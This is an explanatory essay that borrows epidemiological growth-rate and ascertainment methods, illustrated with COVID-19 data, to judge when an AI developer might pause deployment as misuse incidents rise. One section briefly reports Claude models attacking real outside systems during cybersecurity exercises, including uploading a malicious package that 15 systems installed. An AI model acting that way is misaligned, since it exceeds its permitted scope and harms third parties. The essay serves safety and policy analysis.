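# Using epidemic growth-rate methods to time an AI deployment pause after rising misuse incidents

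## The question and the basic measures

An AI developer that sees more and more people using its model for harm can cut off access now, wait for better evidence, or keep the model in service and rely on ordinary measures such as banning the accounts involved. Pausing early takes the model away from many honest users based on a few reports, while pausing late allows harm to continue in the meantime. Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar problem. When a new disease appears, they estimate how fast it is spreading from the first case reports, and governments use the estimates to decide when to restrict public life. The same methods might help a developer decide when to pause, though disease outbreaks and computer crime differ in many ways, including what is counted.

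The companies that face this decision are frontier developers, which make the most capable general-purpose models. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known.

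### What counts as a misuse incident

A misuse incident is an event in which a person uses an AI model to cause or attempt harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). In one case, a Russian espionage actor, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, used Claude to run phishing campaigns, sort stolen data, and rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. In another, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

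Before counting such events, a developer has to choose a unit. GTG-20006 is one incident if the developer counts operations, and more than 20 if it counts targeted organisations. The developer could also count banned accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or around 16 a week, but a single annual total doesn't show whether the rate was growing. Any of these units could work if the developer uses it consistently, but the choice can affect the measured growth rate. If operations became larger, a count of targeted organisations could rise even while the number of operations stayed level.

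The closest legal category is much narrower. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is hurt, and some kinds of deception by a model against its own developer. The espionage campaign and the ShinyHunters thefts probably fall outside all of these. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, points out that the design of any reporting regime depends on how it defines its thresholds. A threshold this high is of little use for measuring growth. A handful of disasters is too few to yield a growth rate, so the count has to include smaller events as well.

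### People who misuse models, and models that misbehave

Most of the incidents AI companies disclosed in the autumn of 2026 were of a different kind. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, although nobody had asked for an attack on a real target. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Later in September, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of model misbehaviour.

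The web page *Risk Areas* identifies the adversary as the user in misuse and as the AI system in misalignment. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists misuse under intentional harm and AI failures under unintentional harm. The distinction matters for a pause because a person who misuses a model needs access to it, so withdrawing access at least bears on the problem. The four Claude incidents, however, took place in tests run before release, and withdrawing the public product would not have prevented them. A tally that mixed the two kinds could therefore lead to the wrong remedy. If even a fraction of those tens of thousands of episodes were added to a misuse count of ten or twenty a week, the misuse would be too small a share of the total to notice.

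### Two kinds of pause

A deployment pause withdraws or restricts users' access to a model for a time. This happened in June 2026, after the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A training pause stops work on a new model while existing models stay available. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). "Pacing" is a looser term. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) uses it to mean slowing the improvement of models enough for safety work to keep up, and says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

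If people are misusing a model already on sale, a training pause still leaves them able to use it. At most, it delays a more capable successor. A deployment pause is therefore the relevant response to a rising misuse count, but it is disruptive. Anthropic objected to the June directive partly on the ground that it recalled a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users.

There is also a respectable case for not pausing at all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* describes it as encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every misuse case in its September report, and concludes that the risks remain manageable. This is some evidence that ordinary safeguards work, but it is weaker than it looks because a company can only publish the cases it caught.

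### The choice governments faced in early 2020

Governments faced a similar decision in February and March 2020. Most countries had few confirmed cases of COVID-19, but the numbers were rising fast, and the strongest measure, a national lockdown, would confine the healthy along with the sick. Governments locked down at very different case counts. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) notes that Italy did so on 9 March with 7,375 confirmed cases, India on 24 March with 434, and South Africa on 27 March with 927. The paper estimates that unchecked epidemics in Europe doubled about every three days. At that pace, 434 cases become 7,375 in about four doublings, or 12 days. This comparison is rough, since countries tested differently and the Indian epidemic may not have grown at the European rate. Britain issued advice on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on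 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry attributed 23,000 additional deaths in England in the first wave to that week's delay.

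### Measuring growth

The case figures for Italy, India and South Africa are cumulative counts, meaning all cases recorded so far. Incidence, the number of new cases in a period such as a day or a week, is the better guide to speed. If a developer records exactly 10 misuse incidents every week, its cumulative count will be 10 after one week, 20 after two, 40 after four and 80 after eight. The total keeps doubling even though the weekly number of incidents stays the same. Each total also contains all the earlier ones, so a smooth curve through the totals can look like far more evidence than it is. For this reason, *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* fits its growth curve to daily incidence and warns that fitting directly to the cumulative count can produce overconfident results.

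The growth rate, r, is the proportional rise in incidence per unit of time. If r stays constant, incidence follows the exponential formula

N(t) = N0 · exp(rt)

where N0 is the incidence at the start and N(t) is the incidence after time t. A growth rate of 0.05 per day means about 5% more new incidents each day than the day before. At r = 0 incidence is steady, and below zero it shrinks.

*Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) explains why this formula suits the early phase of most epidemics. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of new infections is proportional to the number of people already infectious, so infections grow exponentially. Growth slows as susceptible people begin to run out. For misuse, the formula is at first only a description, which fits whenever incidence rises by the same proportion in each period, whatever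 the cause.

The doubling time is the time in which incidence doubles. To find it, set N(t) equal to 2·N0. Then exp(rt) = 2, and so

doubling time = ln 2 / r

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For the British epidemic of March 2020, Pellis and colleagues estimated a growth rate of 0.24 per day, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.24, or 2.9 days. Usage varies as to what doubles. In *The role of different social contexts in shaping influenza transmission* it is the number of new daily cases, whereas in *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt* it is the number of infected people. New incidents are the natural choice for misuse, which has no obvious equivalent of remaining infected.

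Suppose a developer records 10 misuse incidents a week and incidence doubles every 14 days. The growth rate is 0.693 / 14, or just under 0.05 per day. After twelve weeks (84 days, or six doublings), the developer would record 10 · 2^6 = 640 incidents a week.

| Week | Incidents that week | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 40 | 112 |
| 6 | 80 | 249 |
| 8 | 160 | 522 |
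| 10 | 320 | 1,068 |
| 12 | 640 | 2,161 |

The cumulative count includes the odd-numbered weeks. Halfway through the period, the developer sees 80 incidents a week, an eighth of the final weekly figure. More than half of all incidents occur in the last two weeks.

The formula also works in reverse, to give the time left before incidence reaches some level L:

t = ln(L / N0) / r

If the developer's investigators can handle 200 incidents a week, they have ln(20) / 0.0495, or about 60 days, before they fall behind. Pellis and colleagues stress this use of the growth rate. They argue that the growth rate, together with the delay before cases come to light, is often more informative for starting an intervention than a precise value of the better-known reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. Unlike the reproduction number, the growth rate includes information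 about time, but errors in it compound. If the doubling time were 21 days instead of 14, the developer would see 160 incidents a week after 12 weeks, and if it were 7 days, the developer would see 40,960.

### The argument for a growth-based pause

A growth-based pause is a deployment pause that a developer begins because the weekly number of misuse incidents is growing fast, even if it is still small. The argument for it has five premises.

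1. **The count follows real incidents.** When recorded incidents double, actual misuse has roughly doubled too. The count can be incomplete, so long as the share of incidents it captures stays fairly steady.
2. **Early growth can be measured.** While incidence is still in the region of 10 or 20 a week, the developer can estimate r well enough to tell a 14-day doubling time from no growth at all.
3. **Growth will continue without action.** The rise from 10 to 20 is the beginning of the curve that leads to 640. It is not a burst that will die away, nor a steady addition of 10 every two weeks, which would lead to only 70 by week 12.
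4. **Enough time remains after the signal.** The developer can notice the growth, decide and pause, and the pause can take effect, before most of the harm has happened.
5. **A pause slows the growth.** This has to be a claim about misuse as a whole. A developer that withdraws its only model will see its own count fall towards zero whatever the misusers do next, including if they all move to a competitor's model.

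If all five hold, a developer that measures fast growth can prevent many incidents by pausing early, and it has a reason to decide in advance what growth rate would lead it to pause. But the benefits of pausing may still not outweigh the drawbacks. The severity of incidents matters as much as their number, and in a simple count, a failed phishing email and GTG-20006's theft of more than 300,000 national identity records are one incident each. A single sufficiently grave incident could also justify withdrawing a model, even when there is no growth to measure.

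## The incident count and the share of incidents it captures

The argument's first premise is that the count tracks the number of real incidents. No developer sees everything people do with its models, and investigators never review some of what its detectors flag. Epidemiologists call the share of real cases that is counted "ascertainment". The premise requires this share to be steady, though it can be low.

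### The growth identity

Let C(t) be the number of recorded incidents in a period, I(t) the real incidence and a(t) the ascertainment. Then

C(t) = a(t) · I(t)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln C = ln a + ln I. A quantity's growth rate is the speed at which its logarithm changes, so

observed growth = true growth + growth in ascertainment

If a developer catches a steady 5% of incidents, the last term is zero, so the measured growth rate is correct even though the count is 20 times too small. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) checked this in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, using simulated epidemics in which each real case had a one-in-ten chance of being tested. Their estimates of the reproduction number were correct as long as that chance stayed the same. The estimates were too high when it rose steadily and too low when it fell.

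Suppose that misuse is flat, and over one week a developer phases in a detector that catches five times as many incidents as the old one. During that week, the incident count grows at a rate of ln 5 / 7, or 0.23 per day, so it doubles every three days. That is almost exactly the speed of the British COVID-19 epidemic in March 2020, although here the rise comes entirely from better detection. The count then levels off, so anyone who waits will see a one-time jump rather than continued growth. But a rule that compares counts four weeks apart would still show a five-fold rise for another three weeks, equivalent to a doubling time of 12 days.

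Slow drift in the captured share is harder to spot. If the share doubles over four weeks, it adds 0.025 per day to the measured growth rate, which is half the growth rate of misuse that doubles every 14 days. Drift can also hide growth if misusers learn to evade detection. If the captured share halves every 14 days, misuse can double every 14 days while the count stays level.

### Changing case definitions in China

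China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first was very narrow, requiring a link to Wuhan or a wet market there, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence of the virus from a patient's sample. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much each later change raised the share of infections that doctors recorded as cases.

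| Change | What the new version allowed | Rise in the detected share |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 (18 January) | A PCR test instead of sequencing; no need for failed antibiotic treatment | 7.1 times |
| Version 2 to 4 (27 January) | Links to affected areas other than Wuhan; two types of clinical sign instead of three | 2.8 times |
| Version 4 to 5 (4 February) | In Hubei province, diagnosis from symptoms and a chest scan without a virus test | 4.2 times |

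Version 3 only reclassified severity, and the last two versions came too late for the data. Multiplying the estimates for the other three changes gives about an eighty-fold rise in the detected share, though each estimate has a wide margin of error. A separate model in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* puts the detected share at 3.5% before 19 January and 36.6% afterwards. This ten-fold rise occurred around the time of the first change, so the two analyses broadly agree.

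The correction nearly halved the estimated growth rate. For Wuhan before the lockdown of 23 January, Tsang's team estimated a growth rate of 0.15 per day from the raw figures and 0.08 after correction. By the identity, the difference of 0.07 was growth in ascertainment. The correction lengthened the doubling time from 4.5 days to 8.7 in Wuhan, and from 3.6 days to 7.0 in China outside Hubei.

To correct for changes in the case definition, Tsang and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to cases by the date symptoms began, and multiplied it by an unknown factor at each change. They let the growth rate change after the lockdown. They also let each factor apply up to 10 days before the new definition took effect, because doctors diagnosed some patients under a newer definition than the one in force when they fell ill. The method requires the dates of these changes and assumes that each change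 had the same effect in every region.

Other studies dealt with the problem more crudely. When Hubei began to apply version 5 on 12 February, the national count rose by more than 15,000 in one day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* notes that earlier models usually ended their data before the jump. Its own model keeps the later data and sets Wuhan's reporting rate by hand for that day. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* controls for the surge statistically but treats the other definition changes as too minor to matter, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-fold effect in January.

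Even after correction, the epidemic was doubling roughly every week, so a government had good reason to act on either figure. The corrected rate is also much slower than the three-day doubling that Pellis and colleagues estimated for Europe. Conditions may have differed, the correction may have removed some real growth, or expanded testing may have inflated the European figures too. Misuse differs because true growth could be zero, in which case a developer that mistook the effect of a new detector for rising misuse would withdraw a model unnecessarily.

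### Testing that hid growth

Too few tests can cause the opposite error. Once new infections outnumber the available tests, the number of positive results per day stops rising, and the cumulative count climbs in a straight line. *Changes in testing rates could mask the novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19) growth* (Omori, Mizumoto and Chowell, 2020) reports this pattern in Japan, where confirmed cases seemed to grow linearly until 5 March 2020, the day after testing jumped. Meanwhile, the numbers of hospitalised and severely ill patients, which depend less on testing capacity, showed signs of exponential growth. The paper acknowledges that containment measures, selective testing or scattered clusters could also have produced the straight line, so Japan is a plausible but not certain case of hidden growth.

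A developer can face the same limit. If its investigators can complete only 30 cases a week, the weekly count will stay at 30 whether misuse is level or doubling, and any growth will appear only in the backlog.

Omori and colleagues suggest counting cases by the date symptoms began, recording how many tests were done, and tracking severe cases separately. Pitzer and colleagues add the share of tests that come back positive, but that share can mislead on its own. If laboratories test more people with similar symptoms but still find the same fraction of real cases, the positive share falls while the growth rate of cases stays accurate. If officials change who qualifies for a test, the growth rate is wrong, and estimates of the reproduction number can temporarily be off by up to a factor of two. Pitzer and colleagues distinguish these two situations by also looking at total tests. In the United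 States, the positive share fell from 20–25% in early March 2020 to about 15% in mid-March. They attributed the fall to greater testing capacity and did not adjust their growth estimate.

The simplest correction, used in *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*, subtracts the growth rate of tests from the growth rate of cases. This assumes that twice as many tests find twice as many cases. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* found that cases rose less than proportionally with tests from week to week, but proportionally or faster over a month. Subtracting the full growth rate of tests from weekly figures would therefore tend to overcorrect, and could hide part of a real outbreak.

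### How the AI sources make their counts

Public sources on AI incidents have no equivalent of a laboratory test. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count mixes three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often that use leads to harm. For the purposes of a pause, growth in reporting is an error but growth in use is not, because if a model's users double and misuse doubles with them, twice as many people come to harm.

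The AI Incident Database is a public collection drawn mainly from press reports. Members of the public submit material, and editors decide what becomes a numbered incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Editors added another 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of these came from working through older reporting, and at least two are dated 2020. Atherton, an editor of the database, had also noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched earlier local press coverage for more. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political influence category. Atherton warns against reading these clusters as a measure of how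 often harm occurred, and a developer that fitted a growth curve to that category would mostly be measuring one editor's research.

The database also covers far more than misuse. The same batch includes 18 incidents involving robots and other physical systems, and 19 involving errors in legal and other formal records, such as invented citations. Even within a single category, what counts as one incident varies widely. One is a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area, while another is a network of investment scams spread over 15,500 web domains.

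Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. They then estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Entries therefore rose six-fold, while estimated conversations rose at least five thousand-fold. Three of the 12 entries for 2025 were safety tests rather than real cases, and another three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

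The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses an automated news search instead of editors. It groups articles about the same event and labels each event an incident (harm has occurred) or a hazard (harm is plausible). It lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, including Elon Musk warning of human extinction and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. Only one of the nine, a break-in at an internet provider using an AI-assisted hacking tool, was labelled an incident and fits the definition of a misuse incident. The combined count can rise just because officials give more speeches about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this shows only that other AI news grew faster.

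MIT's tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, domain and severity. It tags about half of all incidents as intentional, which makes it useful for separating misuse from malfunction. It isn't a third source and can't confirm a trend in the database, because it inherits every gap and cluster in those reports. Any change to the classifier could also shift the counts, as a new case definition would.

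All three sources depend on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so a well-known developer will appear in them more often than an obscure one with the same record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) adds that the databases may list related events as separate entries. News coverage per incident can also rise as incidents become rarer, as it did for fatal air accidents between 1996 and 2017, according to a study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

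Developers' own figures don't depend on press coverage, but they do depend on the company's effort. A threat report describes operations that investigators found and the company chose to publish, and a total of banned accounts depends on detectors and enforcement rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to build an incident index partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, lists investment in detection as a source of bias and notes that detection and reporting criteria may change over time. If the criteria change, one year's total of bans can't be compared with the next year's.

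| Source | What one entry can be | What can raise the count without more misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A single scam, a network of scams, a robotaxi crash | Press interest, editors' research projects |
| OECD monitor | An event or a warning | More news about AI, changes to the automated search |
| MIT tracker | An AI Incident Database entry with labels | The same as for that database, plus changes to the classifier |
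| Threat reports | An operation | More investigators, a decision to publish more |
| Banned-account totals | An account | New detectors, stricter rules |

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct public incident counts statistically for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention. For self-driving cars, they had 75 incidents over 128 months, with none in more than half of those months, and California's compulsory collision reports to check against. They concluded that such models are inadequate on their own and recommend that expert panels use them as one input. This is fairly strong evidence against basing a pause on a press-based count, since self-driving cars have much better data on use than AI misuse does.

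### The 2025 surge in child-protection reports

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 implies a doubling time of about 81 days.

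The rise had looked even steeper in the first figures for 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* gave 6,835 reports for the first half of 2024 and 440,419 for the first half of 2025, and presented the rise as growing misuse of AI. The New York Times reported a higher figure, 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article.

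Amazon had filed 380,000 of those 485,000 reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The company had been checking data for training its AI models against a database of known abuse images of real children. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that about 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Amazon had also deliberately set a loose matching threshold that produced many false positives, so some of the files probably weren't abuse material.

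Pfefferkorn, who had studied AI-generated abuse material at Stanford, knew that the checkbox was ambiguous but still had to wait six months for an explanation. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the director of NCMEC's CyberTipline called Amazon "an outlier" and said Amazon's reports contained almost no information about where the material came from.

By the end of the year, Amazon accounted for 1.1 million of the 1.5 million. NCMEC breaks down the rest as follows, and each figure is a minimum.

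| Reports in 2025, excluding Amazon AI Services | Number |
|---|---|
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Other companies finding material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | 7,000 |
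| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders possessing, making or trying to make such material. That is about 12% of the headline total.

Real misuse may still have grown a great deal. Comparing 182,000 with all 67,000 reports from 2024 gives a doubling time of a little over eight months. But the 2024 figure may also include reports unrelated to misuse. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If all of those carried the AI label too, the comparable figure for 2024 falls to about 36,000 and the doubling time to about five months. If all 133,000 unclear reports were also misuse, the doubling time falls to just under four months. Nobody can narrow the range much without knowing what the companies meant by the checkbox.

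Even these estimates treat ascertainment as constant, which it wasn't. OpenAI was the second-largest source, and its figures for the first half of 2025 show 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content. Several reports can concern the same user or image. In *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a company spokesperson attributed the rise to extra capacity for reviewing reports, new features for uploading images, and a growing user base. The extra review capacity increased ascertainment, while the other two factors could reflect real growth in misuse. The statement doesn't break down the rise by cause.

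Companies also failed to label much of the AI-generated material they reported. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labeled just over 11,000. CyberTipline reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 after a new law made them compulsory, much as case counts rise when a disease's case definition is widened.

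The best sign that some of the growth is real comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds abuse images online. It found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Its count can depend on how hard analysts look, but it doesn't depend on Amazon's scans or NCMEC's checkbox.

### Fixes that a developer can borrow

Some of the epidemiologists' remedies carry over easily. A developer can write down what counts as a misuse incident and keep that definition fixed for as long as it wants to measure growth. When it has to change the definition or install a new detector, it can run the old and new versions side by side on the same traffic for a few weeks, which Tsang's team couldn't do, and measure how many more incidents the new one finds. If the new detector finds five times as many, the developer divides its counts by five. This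 works only if the developer keeps the old detector running. Misusers may also adapt to one detector sooner than to the other, so the ratio could drift.

A developer should also rely on a single stable source, preferably its own records, and split the count by detection channel. NCMEC's surge would have misled few people if the first published figures had separated training-data scans from users' attempts to make images. Pooling counts from several developers is riskier. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92% of the countries it examined departed from the World Health Organization's common case definitions, and AI developers don't yet have a common definition.

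Omori's advice to watch severe cases suggests keeping a second, smaller count of incidents that victims or police report to the developer. A new internal detector would leave that count largely unchanged. These reports may be too few to estimate a growth rate, but they can show whether a surge in the main count also appears in reports from outside the company.

Another fix is to divide the incident count by a measure of detection effort, most naturally the number of sessions that the developer's staff or software reviewed. Suppose reviewers check 50,000 sessions in one week and find 10 incidents, then check 250,000 the next and find 50. The count has risen five-fold, but the rate is still 0.2 per thousand sessions, so there is no sign of growth. Like the share of COVID-19 tests that are positive, this rate depends on which cases are checked. If reviewers start with the most suspicious sessions,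 a smaller share of the extra 200,000 will contain incidents. Reviewers might then find 25 incidents in total instead of 50, and the rate would halve even though misuse hadn't changed.

Dividing incidents by the number of users or sessions on the whole service shows whether use is becoming more dangerous, which is a separate question from how fast incidents are growing. Mengesha's framework divides harm by use and sorts the results into four categories. In its basic form, it classes a harm as "Mitigating" and advises continued monitoring when the harm grows exactly as fast as use. That is sensible for judging safeguards, but a harm in this category could be doubling every two weeks if use were doubling too. A developer deciding whether to pause needs the growth rate of incidents, corrected for detection effort, and should track the rate per user separately.

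### Random surveys and sampled traffic

Health authorities can also test a random sample of people, whether or not they feel ill. The results don't depend on who comes forward for a test, which is why *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* compares random samples with ordinary case counts when testing rates change. No such survey is possible for AI misuse as a whole, because nobody has a list of misusers to sample from, and people who are committing fraud have little reason to answer questions about it.

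A developer could, however, sample its own traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an online platform that estimates every day what share of the content people see breaks its rules. The system samples content at random but favors items with high risk scores. A language model labels the sample, and the system weights each item to correct for the uneven selection. Because the labels don't come from the detectors that remove content, the estimate stays comparable when the platform tightens or loosens enforcement. Across policies, the results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a count of reports would have been a poor substitute.

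Misuse would be harder to sample because it is probably much rarer. If one session in 100,000 involves misuse, a purely random sample needs 2.5 million sessions to find about 25 cases, and chance would still leave an error of around 20%. Sampling suspicious sessions more heavily reduces the number that need review, but only if the risk scores are reasonably good.

Checking a few unflagged sessions takes less work and is still worthwhile. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which measures users' hostility towards chatbots, mostly verified messages that its detectors had flagged. When people checked 29 unflagged messages, they found four that the detectors had missed, or 14%, with a plausible range of 5.5% to 31%. A sample that small can't measure growth, but a larger one repeated monthly would show whether the missed share was changing. Reviewers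 would need to see more than single messages, because an espionage operation can consist of hundreds of requests that each look like ordinary programming.

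## The growth rate and the doubling time

The argument's second premise is that a developer can measure growth early, while it records only 10 or 20 incidents a week. In January 2020, several research teams tried to measure the early growth of COVID-19 in Wuhan. Some estimated that the epidemic was doubling about once a week, and others every two or three days. An epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days grows about 17-fold in 30 days, while one that doubles every three days grows about 1,000-fold.

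### Conflicting estimates for Wuhan

Li, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia*, estimated a doubling time of 7.4 days, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 14 days. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value 95 times in 100 if its assumptions hold.) The team had records of the first 425 confirmed cases, up to 22 January, but estimated growth only from people who fell ill between 10 December and 4 January. Wuhan announced the outbreak on 31 December, and the team expected doctors to find a larger share of infections soon afterwards, which would have made growth look faster than it was. Stopping at 4 January limited that error but left few cases. Only 47 of the 425 patients fell ill before 1 January, and 26 of those had links to the seafood market at the centre of the first cluster. The team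 fitted its growth model to patients without such links, so it had at most 21 cases from 10 to 31 December.

Wu, Leung and Leung (2020), in *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread*, estimated the size of Wuhan's epidemic from infected travellers detected abroad instead of the city's own case counts. About 3,600 of the 19 million people in the area served by Wuhan's airport flew abroad each day, so the team could calculate how large an epidemic would send that many infected people abroad. They estimated a doubling time of 6.4 days, with an interval of 5.8 to 7.1 days. This interval is much narrower than Li's, although it is based on only a few dozen travellers. The team estimated only the reproduction number and assumed the other values, including a typical time between successive cases taken from SARS. The interval allows for chance in the number of infected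 travellers, but not for errors in those assumptions.

*High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the far heavier travel within China. Mobile-phone data showed between 40,000 and 140,000 people a day leaving Wuhan for other provinces before the lockdown. The team built one model from the dates when the first known infected person reached each of 26 provinces, and another from daily counts of cases that other provinces had imported from Hubei. Both gave a doubling time of just over two days. As a check, the team fitted a curve to reported deaths in Hubei, which depend less on testing, and found growth of 0.22 to 0.27 per day, or a doubling time of about three days. When the team assumed that other provinces had been getting better at finding cases during January, the doubling time rose to 3.3 days in the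 worst case.

Muniz-Rodriguez, Chowell and colleagues (2020) took a simpler approach in *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*. They read each province's doubling time directly off the official totals from 20 January onward.

| Source | Data | Period | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Wuhan patients without market links, by date of illness | 10 December–4 January | 7.4 (4.2–14) |
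| Wu and colleagues | Travellers from Wuhan diagnosed abroad | 25 December–19 January | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) |
| Sanche and colleagues, first model | First arrivals in 26 provinces | Up to late January | 2.4 (1.9–3.3) |
| Sanche and colleagues, second model | Daily imported cases outside Hubei | 19–26 January | 2.3 (2.0–2.7) |
| Muniz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Official cumulative total for Hubei | 20 January–9 February | 2.5 (2.4–2.6) |

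Several of these intervals don't overlap, so chance alone can't explain the differences. Sanche's team blamed the slower estimates on small numbers, weak early surveillance and the small share of residents who flew abroad. The estimates also cover different periods, and the epidemic may really have sped up between December and January.

Official counts could not establish the growth rate. In the figures that Muniz-Rodriguez's team collected, Hubei's cumulative total stayed at 41 from 10 to 15 January, with no new cases reported. It then rose from 45 to 198 in the three days to 19 January, which implies a doubling time of 1.4 days. On 27 January, when China widened its case definition, Hubei added 1,291 cases, up from 371 the day before.

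Even with hindsight, researchers have not agreed on one doubling time. *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China* gives 3.6 days for the period before strong controls, while Tsang's team corrected for the changes in case definition and estimated 8.7 days.

### Agreement across Europe

By March 2020 the virus was spreading in many countries, so researchers could compare separate outbreaks. Pellis and colleagues estimated doubling times for every European country with more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 27 March. The estimates ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days and averaged just under three. They also found that in Italy, the number of occupied hospital and intensive care beds grew at about the same rate as confirmed cases, while deaths grew faster.

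The agreement between data sources is more persuasive than the precision of any one of them. A testing drive in one country can inflate its case count for a few days, but testing drives are unlikely to inflate counts in a dozen countries at the same rate, and more testing doesn't put more people in intensive care. The data did show that European governments should not plan around a doubling time of a week, though they don't prove that Wuhan's epidemic had grown as fast.

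Until mid-March, the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies assumed a doubling time of five to six days, based largely on Chinese data. On 20 March, Pellis's team and a team from Public Health England separately presented estimates of about three days to the group's modelling subgroup, and the group quickly revised its figure.

The estimates published in journals also tended to be slower than those in preprints. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*, written while the evidence was still coming in, found doubling times of 6.4 to 7.4 days in three published studies and 2.9 to 4.6 days in two preprints, so a government that trusted only journal articles would have planned for the slower epidemic.

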